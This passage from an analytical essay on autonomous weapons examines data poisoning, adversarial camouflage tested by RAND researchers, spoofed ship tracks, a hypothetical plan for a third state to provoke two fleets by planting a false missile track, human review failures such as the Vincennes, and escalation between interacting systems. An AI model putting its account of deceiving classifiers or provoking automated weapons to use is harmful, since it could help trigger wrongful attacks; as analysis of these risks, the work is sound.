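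Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later makes mistakes. A model learns patterns in its training images, so if enough of the images labelled "tank" actually show lorries with a particular marking, it may learn that the marking means "tank". It will still do well on test images without the marking, so ordinary testing may miss the fault, and the attacker can exploit it much later. The attacker needs access to the training data or to a supplier of data or ready-made models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists learned models, specialised data, software, the run-time environment and hardware as parts of an AI system that may be vulnerable.

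### Three aims, and why provocation is different

A deceiver may want to hide a target, to make the weapon waste its fire on a worthless object such as an inflatable tank, or to make it attack something its owner would spare. In February 2023, four tankers hid their location by broadcasting false tracks in the western Black Sea. Global Fishing Watch found that they were actually hundreds of miles away.

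During a war, hiding targets from a weapon or making it waste fire mostly makes it less useful to its owner. Making it attack the wrong party can bring in a new enemy or, in peacetime, start a war. Leys (2020), in the law journal article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, discusses this aim under the heading "spoofing and behavioral hacking", by which he means an adversary's efforts to trigger an undesirable reaction from an AI system. An adversary or a third party could feed a weapon information designed to make it fire first.

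Leys's example uses the Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for radars. The armed group Hamas has fired rockets from places such as schools to provoke Israeli return fire, but the rockets may strengthen Israel's claim to be acting in self-defence. Leys suggests that Hamas could instead put a targeting radar on the roof of a school and wait for a Harpy to attack it, so that Israel appears to have fired the first shot. In this hypothetical case, the Harpy detects a real radar and classifies it correctly, and the only deception is the radar's location.

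Provocation is also easier than hiding in one respect, because it has to succeed only once. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if camouflage fooled a video system in 99 per cent of frames, the system would still identify a vehicle correctly about every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is often enough to track it. By the same calculation, a pattern that made a bus look like a missile launcher in only 1 per cent of frames would cause a false detection about every 3.3 seconds.

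Designers can guard against this by requiring a label to persist over many frames before the weapon acts on it. That works well if the errors in successive frames are independent, as the RAND calculation assumes. But when a camera records the same pattern from almost the same angle, the error will often repeat, which would help both someone hiding from the weapon and someone trying to provoke an attack.

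### Why average error rates mislead under attack

Suppose a classifier in ordinary use raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless objects, and all of these errors involve one kind of lorry under a low sun. An attacker who discovers this weakness can park such a lorry in view at sunset and expect a false alarm nearly every time.

A second sensor also helps less than usual, because an attacker who deceives both at once makes them fail together. The base-rate calculation from the previous section still applies, but it requires the false-alarm rate under attack, which tests on ordinary data can't measure.

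Deceiving several sensors is harder than deceiving one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern over a target might fool a camera but wouldn't fool a radar or a system that detects radio signals. An attacker can get around this by using a real object, like the radar on the school roof, which every sensor will detect. An attacker can also enter the network where software combines the sensors' readings and change the result.

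An attacker's timing matters as much as the choice of sensor. The operator who shot down flight 752 was expecting an attack and couldn't reach his command centre. Those conditions are close to ideal for an attacker who wants an air-defence unit to fire at the wrong aircraft, and the attacker could help create them by jamming communications.

### A false track between two fleets

Suppose that countries A and B both have fleets patrolling a disputed strait, with autonomous defences switched on. A third country, C, wants them to fight. It plants a false track that looks like a missile flying from B's fleet towards A's. For A's weapons to fire at something that belongs to B, six conditions must hold:

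1. The false track has to reach the data on which A's weapons act. An entry on a public ship-tracking website would not be enough, while a false radar echo or a false report on A's data link might be.
2. The track has to meet A's criteria for a threat, such as speed, altitude and direction.
3. A's other sensors have to confirm the track or be unable to check it, or else the software has to discount their disagreement.
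4. A's rules have to let the weapons fire at such a track before anybody has been hit, and without a person's approval.
5. Anyone supervising the weapons has to fail to stop them in time.
6. The shot has to endanger something real. An interceptor that A fires at a phantom missile will hit only air, so C needs to attach the false label to one of B's actual aircraft or boats, or A's rules need to include firing back at the apparent launcher.

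B's weapons will fire only if they register A's shot as an attack and B's rules allow an automatic reply. C no longer needs to deceive anyone, because A's missile is real.

If A and B went to war over this, it would be a catalytic conflict, a war that a third state provokes between two others. Cold War strategists feared that a smaller nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other, and they used the related term "catalytic war" for this.

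If each of the six conditions independently had an even chance of holding, C's plan would get A to fire in about 1 attempt in 64. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it would work slightly more than half the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and the conditions aren't independent. An intruder in A's data link might satisfy the first three together, and C can wait until A has loosened its rules. But every failed attempt gives A and B a chance to discover what C is doing, which might unite them against it.

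The fourth condition seems the most important, because A controls it completely. If A allows its autonomous weapons to fire only at objects about to hit its own ships, a false track is much less likely to hurt anyone in B's fleet.

### False ship tracks and navigation interference

Someone has planted false warship tracks on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the public ship-tracking network. In an interview broadcast by KENW (2021), the analyst Bjorn Bergman described false tracks for nearly a hundred ships, almost all military, from more than a dozen countries. Many tracks placed American and European warships in the contested waters off Russian-occupied Crimea, and Bergman thought someone had put quite a bit of effort into making them plausible. Engadget reports more than 100 faked locations since August 2020, including those of the British aircraft carrier Queen Elizabeth and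 the American destroyer Roosevelt.

The fakes did not lead to a major confrontation. Bergman's team exposed them by comparing sources. According to Engadget, all the false messages came from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' true positions. A navy also knows where its own ships are, and a rival's radar would show empty sea where the false track was. The false tracks reached only a database that civilians use, so the incidents are better evidence of motive and effort than of a working attack on a weapon.

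Interference with satellite navigation has since become routine in some areas. Jacobs notes that it was blamed for disrupted aircraft navigation over Europe, including on a plane carrying the president of the European Commission in 2025. There has been far more of it in the Gulf since the war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that at least 1,000 ships had navigation problems in the war's first days. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, cites more than 600 disruptions within 24 hours in early March. An expert witness told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). These figures count different things, so they don't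 establish a trend, but they leave little doubt that the interference is widespread.

It is less certain who was responsible. The National describes Iran as the primary instigator. Analysts quoted by The Insider thought other coastal states, possibly including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, might also be involved. A state has a defensive reason to do this, since false positions can misdirect satellite-guided weapons, and the ships may have been affected only because they were nearby. If so, many civilian crews experienced the side effects of an attempt to manipulate what weapons perceive.

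Some of the false tracks looked like meaningful movements. In March, vessels off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, Schuler reports. The tracking company MarineTraffic concluded that the movements weren't real because they contradicted the ships' reported headings and other movements at the time. The company said the pattern differed from the usual clusters around a single point. It is unknown whether anyone meant the tracks to look like a convoy.

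An incident in November 2026 was more clearly deliberate. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", that appeared on some tracking platforms on 22 November. By the next day, based on its signals, it seemed to have passed the American naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, which no vessel from Iran had done since the United States reimposed the blockade in July. Analysts believe the position was fake and the ship may not exist. It had no permanent identification number from the International Maritime Organization and no earlier voyages, and several other tracking services did not show it. Some analysts suspected that Tehran wanted to show how much trouble it could still cause for the oil trade.

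People exposed this forgery within about a day by checking other records. A weapon that has to decide in seconds can't make the same checks, but it could use its own radar to confirm that there was no tanker.

Attempts to detect spoofing also produce false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a technical study, describes inferring spoofing from ship-tracking data as "inherently uncertain". A simple rule that flags any vessel whose position suddenly jumps will flag a great many. Some of these are several transmitters sharing a placeholder identity number, occasionally under a name such as "NATO SHIP", and other jumps may come from errors in decoding the message. A government that searches its data for enemy manipulation will therefore find some ordinary faults that resemble it.

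### What happened when researchers attacked image recognition

The RAND study is useful because it followed attacks from the computer to the field. Zhang and colleagues imagined one side using AI to find a valuable enemy asset while the other tried to hide it. They examined camera images, radar images and intercepted speech.

Their first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple model to sort small pictures into ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it got 73 per cent right. They then altered the pictures using different amounts of knowledge about the model. An attacker with full knowledge could calculate the changes directly, while one with less had to build a substitute model and hope that pictures that fooled it would also fool the real one.

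| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave the defender little protection here, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the result may hold only for this set of very similar pictures. The attacker was also able to change every pixel digitally, which someone outside an enemy's network can't do.

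The attack worked much less well in the field test. The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others on the ground, all designed with full knowledge of the three detection models they wanted to fool. Detection fell to almost zero when they added such patterns to images digitally. The printed patterns made the models split the Jeep into two objects from about 100 feet, so they had trouble locating it, but had no effect from greater heights because the camera could not make them out. The researchers estimate that an attacker might need patterns the size of football fields to defeat surveillance from realistic distances.

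The trial was small, and the models were not well suited to it. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even with no pattern on it. Still, it is a rare physical test in conditions resembling military ones, and the gap between the digital and printed results is large.

The height limit may matter less for some autonomous weapons. A small attack drone comes within 100 feet of its target by the end of its flight, so it might see a pattern that a surveillance aircraft would miss. It would then have little time to look again. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

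The researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots in radar images. Placing one on each vehicle cut the model's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score to 56, so a defender who noticed the trick could almost cancel its effect.

### How far the objections go

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that those papers reported their best examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* likewise warns that the attacks in many academic papers may fail in real conditions.

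Simpler methods may also work better. In the speech experiments, software identified the speaker correctly in 82 per cent of unaltered recordings. A calculated adversarial alteration lowered this to 70 per cent, whereas adding static lowered it to 56 per cent and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. An army with a limited budget would presumably add static instead. The same reasoning applies to weapons that use cameras. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, for example, were covered with plastic sheeting rather than mathematically optimised stickers.

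These objections weaken the case for adversarial patterns. They do much less to weaken the premise, which requires only that some form of manipulation works. An attacker who uses an inflatable tank or a borrowed radar instead is still manipulating the weapon. The RAND study tested whether an attacker could make a system miss something. It deliberately left deception for future work, so it provides no direct evidence on whether an attacker could make a weapon fire at the wrong thing. Its field results date from 2022, and both attacks and defences have developed since.

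A related objection is that anyone with access to the enemy's computers has better options than fooling an AI model. The 2025 survey considers ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in. *Test and Evaluation Challenges*, the larger work behind the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, but adds that the US Air Force cannot test for every potential cyber vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues observe that an intruder could do something more destructive than alter images. The objection holds for an enemy who wants to win a battle, but a third country that wants two others to fight would gain little by disabling a weapon. It would rather have the weapon work and aim at the wrong side.

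Cross-checking is the best answer to the premise that an adversary can manipulate what a weapon perceives. It exposed both the false warships and the false tanker, and it makes most single-sensor tricks much harder. But it depends on how the software handles disagreement. Zhang and colleagues recount a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car had radar, a camera and lidar, which senses with lasers. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her previous movements each time, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. An adversary who could cause similar confusion might not need to deceive every sensor.

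### Provoking a weapon with real behaviour

An adversary may be able to manipulate an autonomous weapon without giving it false data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes an imaginary American fighter jet patrolling a disputed zone in the South China Sea with four autonomous drones as escorts. A Chinese drone harasses the patrol and flies so close that one escort's software registers an imminent danger to the jet. The escort is too near to shoot safely, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness.

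In this scenario, the sensors measure the Chinese drone's position correctly. The collision could happen without anyone on the Chinese side planning it, but someone who knew the escort's rules could also cause it deliberately by flying a cheap drone to just the right distance. The better an opponent understands when a weapon will fire, the more easily it can make the weapon fire. Leys argues that an autonomous weapon programmed to be perfectly predictable would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy.

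Commanders want to know in advance what their own weapons will do, but an opponent who learns a weapon's rules can set them off deliberately. Keeping the rules secret helps only until an opponent has probed the weapon often enough to work them out. Making the weapon respond unpredictably would defeat some provocations, but its owners could no longer be sure when it might start shooting. For a patrol in peacetime, predictable and very restrictive rules would be safer, because an opponent who knows them can gain little by setting them off.

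There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone tricking an autonomous weapon into attacking the wrong party. Leys's cases are hypothetical, the false ship tracks misled people and entered databases, and the RAND researchers used cameras and software without weapons. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because fully autonomous weapons are still new to the battlefield and armed forces rarely publish their failures. A successful deception could also look like a malfunction or an intentional attack to outsiders, and whoever was behind it would have good reason to keep it secret.

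## What a human check catches and what it misses

A false radar echo or an outdated map does no harm if a person notices the mistake before the weapon fires. The third premise, that people will miss some of these errors, is almost certainly true, but how many they miss depends heavily on what the reviewer can know and do.

To stop a mistaken attack, a reviewer needs information that the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and the authority and willingness to refuse. The information might be an airline timetable, or the knowledge that the country across the border has no reason to attack today. Time can run out quickly because, as Scharre notes, a supervisor has to realise that the system is behaving wrongly and then work out what to do. Even an officer with the authority to refuse may be unwilling to, because rejecting a real alarm could mean losing a ship and its crew, and firing can seem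 the safer choice.

### A second look at the same display

The air-defence system in the earlier example followed 10,000 tracks and flagged about 110 of them, of which 9.9 were hostile on average. Suppose it shows its reviewer only a label and a score for each flagged track, and these look the same for real threats and false alarms. Whether the reviewer approves every track or refuses half of them at random, 9 per cent of the approved tracks will be hostile, because random refusals remove hostile and harmless tracks in the same proportion.

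Now suppose the reviewer can telephone civilian air traffic control. A call exposes 90 per cent of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5 per cent of the real threats. The reviewer will then approve 9.4 hostile tracks and 10 harmless ones, so nearly half of those approved will be hostile. If the reviewer trusts the label and skips the call half the time, only 15 per cent of the approved tracks will be hostile. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that most of the benefit comes from the outside information, and that a reviewer who often neglects it loses most of the benefit.

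Showing the reviewer more of the machine's data helps them catch some errors. If the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a person looking at the camera image may see the bus. The same image won't show that the drone is a kilometre from the position its navigation system reports, or that an apparent launcher is an inflatable decoy. The display used by the operator who shot down flight 752 also didn't show that his radar was misaligned.

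### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

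Petrov expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since its purpose would be to destroy Soviet forces before they could retaliate, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The satellites measured only flashes of light, and his reasoning about strategy added information they could not provide. Ground radars had not detected any missiles, although they could do so only once the missiles had risen above the horizon. He also knew that engineers had rushed the satellite system into service, and he didn't fully trust it.

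He had a few minutes to decide, and his job gave him the authority to call the alarm false, but it was less certain that he would. In later interviews, the source of most of the detailed account, he put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He also said that his colleagues, who were career soldiers trained to follow orders, might have acted differently. It is unclear what would have happened if he had passed on the warning, because the decision to launch would still have been up to Soviet leaders.

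The fault also happened to produce an implausible attack. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, Petrov's reasoning about numbers would have suggested that the attack was real. A more realistic false attack appeared in the United States in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system and screens showed a mass Soviet attack. American officers exposed the mistake by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. This method depends less on luck because it works even when the false attack looks realistic, provided the stations do not share the fault.

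### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming in to attack. US Navy investigators later examined recordings from Aegis, the combat system that combined radar data and controlled the ship's missiles. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification (IFF) code.

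Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, people's preference for their own judgement over a machine's despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. The Navy's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the correct altitude and code, which people then had to read and interpret. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Some reported that it was descending.

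The crew also relied on a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator who obtained it had left his query equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner flew on. The crew accepted this reading, which fitted an attack, and overlooked the readings that did not, so their mistake was not simply distrust of their machines.

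The investigators suspected that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data without realising it, a pattern known as scenario fulfilment. The crew had some reason to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the frigate USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the Stark's crew failed to recognise the threat in time. The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes to decide whether to fire. The information he needed was on board and he had full authority to hold fire, but in the middle of a battle neither he nor his crew reconciled the contradictory readings.

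The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, tracked the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat, but he did not intervene before the Vincennes fired. His second opinion, formed under less pressure, could have saved the airliner if the two ships had had a routine for settling such disagreements.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case happened early in the war between the United States and Iran. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, according to US Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived.

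The statement does not mention a Kuwaiti aircraft. That detail comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited three people familiar with initial reports. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) summarises the Journal's account that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and brought down all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone could not confirm this independently but found it plausible because the damage visible in video of one falling jet and the survival of all six crew members fitted small air-to-air missiles better than the larger ones that ground batteries usually fire. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that experts later examined images and reached a similar conclusion about at least one of the jets.

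The pilot's reason for firing is still not publicly known. A former American fighter pilot quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* called the incident "perplexing". He said that a pilot on an air-defence mission should first query the other aircraft's transponder, and that even a missing reply does not justify an attack unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. NDTV adds that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their identification systems switched on, and that an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

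Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report that relays the *Journal*'s account at third hand, says that Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and declared the F-15Es hostile as soon as they appeared on radar. This detail is unconfirmed. If it is true, the pilot may have been told the aircraft were hostile before he could see them, and his error would resemble that of a reviewer who accepts a machine's classification. If not, the misjudgement may have been his alone.

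Official publications have not settled the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets only as losses to friendly fire over Kuwait. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explains that the research service works from open sources and has no access to classified damage assessments. The military may therefore know more than it has published.

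Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an autonomous system chose the targets. For now, the case is best treated as evidence that a trained person can misidentify friendly aircraft three times in a row.

### Automation bias in experiments

Petrov doubted a machine that was wrong, but people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. This bias can lead them to act on bad advice, or to do nothing about a danger because the machine has raised no alarm. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned in training to trust their software, are a likely example.

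*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military identification task. The participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

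After most answers, respondents received a recommendation. The survey described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Respondents could then keep or change their answer, except in some control rounds in which they received no advice.

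Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI and familiarity with it. In the researchers' statistical model, the rate rises from 20 per cent for people with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

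These figures are not rates of automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Respondents also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. The low rate among people who know the most about AI is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

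In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Answers changed, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

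The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. They also took into account whether the adviser had been properly tested, while the civilians barely did. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports overall rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians in its text, but 14 and 23 per cent in its summary tables. On either set of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often.

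To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn and colleagues looked at easier rounds in which respondents could verify the answer themselves. The civilians followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9 per cent of the cases examined. The researchers conclude that cadets were less prone to this error and suggest that military education may help, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice.

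Neither experiment put anyone in danger. Respondents also had the advantage of giving their own answer before they saw the machine's. At a real console the label usually comes first, and a reviewer who has not yet formed an opinion may find it harder to disagree. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that designs offer the best protection when they make people verify the output independently. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the label might therefore help, if there is time.

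Reliable automation may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 999 correct targets has had little practice at refusing one and little reason to expect the next to be wrong.

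### Whether people or machines make fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually cause fewer civilian deaths than soldiers do, though he does not claim they would be perfect. A robot has no fear or anger, and because it does not need to protect its own life, it can wait for better information before it fires. He has cited the Vincennes as an example of scenario fulfilment that a machine might avoid.

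The Vincennes case supports his claim about frightened people, and Kuwait may as well. But neither case shows how an autonomous weapon would have performed. Aegis had recorded the correct altitude, but an autonomous version would also have needed rules for weighing that altitude against the stray military code. In the British Tornado case, the computer made the mistake. A fair test would give people and machines the same ambiguous targets and compare their wrong attacks and missed threats. There appears to be no published test of this kind for fully autonomous weapons.

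Arkin's argument about self-preservation is sound for an unmanned aircraft, but the benefit comes from having nobody on board. A person who flies a drone from a distant base is equally safe and can also wait. The argument is weaker for a system that defends a ship, because holding fire puts the people on board at risk whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that machines may well outperform them under normal conditions, but he worries about what happens outside those conditions. An autonomous system follows its program even when the situation has changed so much that a person would stop and reconsider. He therefore sees the person who approves each attack as a natural fail-safe. He also warns that weapons of the same type can share a fault and fail together, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes.

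Whether errors are shared or separate can matter even when the average error rate is the same. Suppose 100 air-defence posts each track a harmless aircraft. If each post has a human operator with an independent 1 per cent chance of firing, there will be one wrong shot on average and a 63 per cent chance of at least one, but practically no chance that all 100 will fire. If identical autonomous weapons replace the operators, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes them all fire, the average is still one wrong shot. The chance of any wrong shot falls to 1 per cent, but if the fault occurs, all 100 posts will fire at once.

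Scharre is right that the shared fault could cause a much larger disaster, but if a single wrong shot is enough to start a war, the identical weapons are safer in this example. The assumption that people err independently is also too generous. A general alert affects every operator, and a mistaken report can spread through a control room, as it did on the Vincennes. In Kuwait, if the reported account is correct, one pilot's mistaken belief led to three shots. Petrov and the captain of the Sides are better evidence for Scharre. Petrov reached a conclusion that his colleagues might not have reached, and the captain reached one that a neighbouring crew did not.

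Scharre prefers a team in which the machine contributes speed and reliability and the person contributes flexibility. A 2016 UNIDIR paper on safety and accidents in autonomous weapons argues that such teams are not enough on their own. The experiments partly support this, because even people who could check the answer sometimes followed bad advice. The Minab strike supports it in a different way, since commanders there set aside warnings about old records.

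The Kuwait case may also turn out to support UNIDIR's position. The pilot's ability to make a proper check may have depended on whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, whether Kuwaiti controllers had the Americans' flight plans, and who declared the jets hostile. A second person in the cockpit could not have changed any of these.

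## What happens when opposing autonomous systems react to each other

Most of the errors described so far ended after one side fired. The fourth premise is that an opponent's systems can respond to an error and make it worse. Two American crews came close to this in Iraq in 2003, when an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar, Scharre writes, had locked on to his aircraft. The pilot took the radar beam as a threat, and his missile could in turn have been a valid target for the battery. He destroyed the radar, which ended the exchange, and nobody died.

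### Why testing one system is not enough

A navy can test its autonomous defences against target drones and simulated missiles and count how often they fire by mistake, but it can't test them against a rival fleet's current software, which the rival keeps secret. When the systems of two navies, A and B, meet, each system's actions become data for the other. If A's drones turn towards B's ship, B's system may register a threat and switch on a targeting radar. A's drones will then detect the radar, and whether they fire may depend on what B has set its system to do next.

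A can build a substitute opponent from intelligence reports and captured equipment, or run its system against a copy of itself. Practice against a copy can produce very strong players. Leys describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, which learned the board game Go only by playing itself and beat an earlier version trained on human games by 100 to 0. But both players in Go follow the same published rules, while a rival's weapon may follow rules that A has never seen. Leys also notes that some of AlphaGo Zero's strategies were new to experts. Soldiers may find it hard to interpret a weapon that behaves in unfamiliar ways, and an opposing weapon may interpret it even less accurately.

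In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed the price of an obscure textbook about flies to $23.7 million, Leys writes. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out the two rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to undercut it. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, possibly because that seller had no copy and would have had to buy one. Either rule works well against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.268 in every round, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

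Interacting programs can also learn restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2017 that programs competing to collect apples in a simple game attacked each other more when apples were scarce. In both experiments, the programs practiced against each other for a very long time. Opposing weapons that meet for the first time in a crisis would not have had that practice, so the pricing study is weak evidence that they would show restraint.

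### Normal accidents and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters that arise when small failures combine in ways nobody anticipated. He thought they were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event triggers the next with little time or room to intervene.

Scharre illustrates this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes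 and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Scharre sees the same pattern in the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 to a Patriot missile in 2003. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. One battery then displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The operator either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, so this change made it fire. Army investigators could not explain why the missile then hit the F/A-18. On this account, the operator launched the missile unintentionally and provided hardly any check on the system.

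Uncrewed ships may be especially prone to chains of failures. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, point out that the computers monitoring the engines and cooling pumps would need the power and cooling those machines supply. On a crewed ship, a sailor might notice an odd noise from a generator or water in the fuel. Without a crew, a small fault could cut power to the network that should report it.

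Perrow claims that such accidents are inevitable but gives no rate, which makes the claim less informative. If a dangerous combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day, the chance of at least one reaches 50 per cent after about 19 years. At 1 in 10 million, that takes about 19,000 years. Scharre acknowledges that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s, as engineers learned from earlier failures.

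Military rivals would find it harder to learn in this way. Everyone who runs a power plant wants it to be safe, but *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) expects armed forces to search continually for weaknesses that make an enemy's AI misbehave. Two hostile fleets may also be as tightly coupled as a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody designed the combination or is responsible for shutting it down.

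### A minimal model of an exchange

Suppose one side's system registers an attack of size 1 that never happened. Each side automatically answers whatever it registers with *k* times as much force. The first real response then has size *k*, the second *k*², and the *n*th *k*ⁿ. The exchange fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

| Response ratio *k* | Tenth response | Twentieth response | Total force used in 20 responses |
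|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 38 | 224 |

A modest difference in *k* determines whether an exchange stays an incident or becomes a battle. Even the exchange that fades does some harm, because the two sides together use four times the force of an attack that never happened.

If the two sides have different ratios, the product of the ratios determines whether the exchange grows or fades. When A answers with 1.5 times the force and B with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the force by 0.9, so the exchange fades despite A's aggressive setting. If A's ratio is instead 0.9, a test exchange between A's system and a copy of itself will fade, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. Against a rival with a ratio of 1.3, the product is 1.17 and the exchange will grow. A therefore cannot predict the result from its own ratio alone, even if it has measured that ratio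 correctly.

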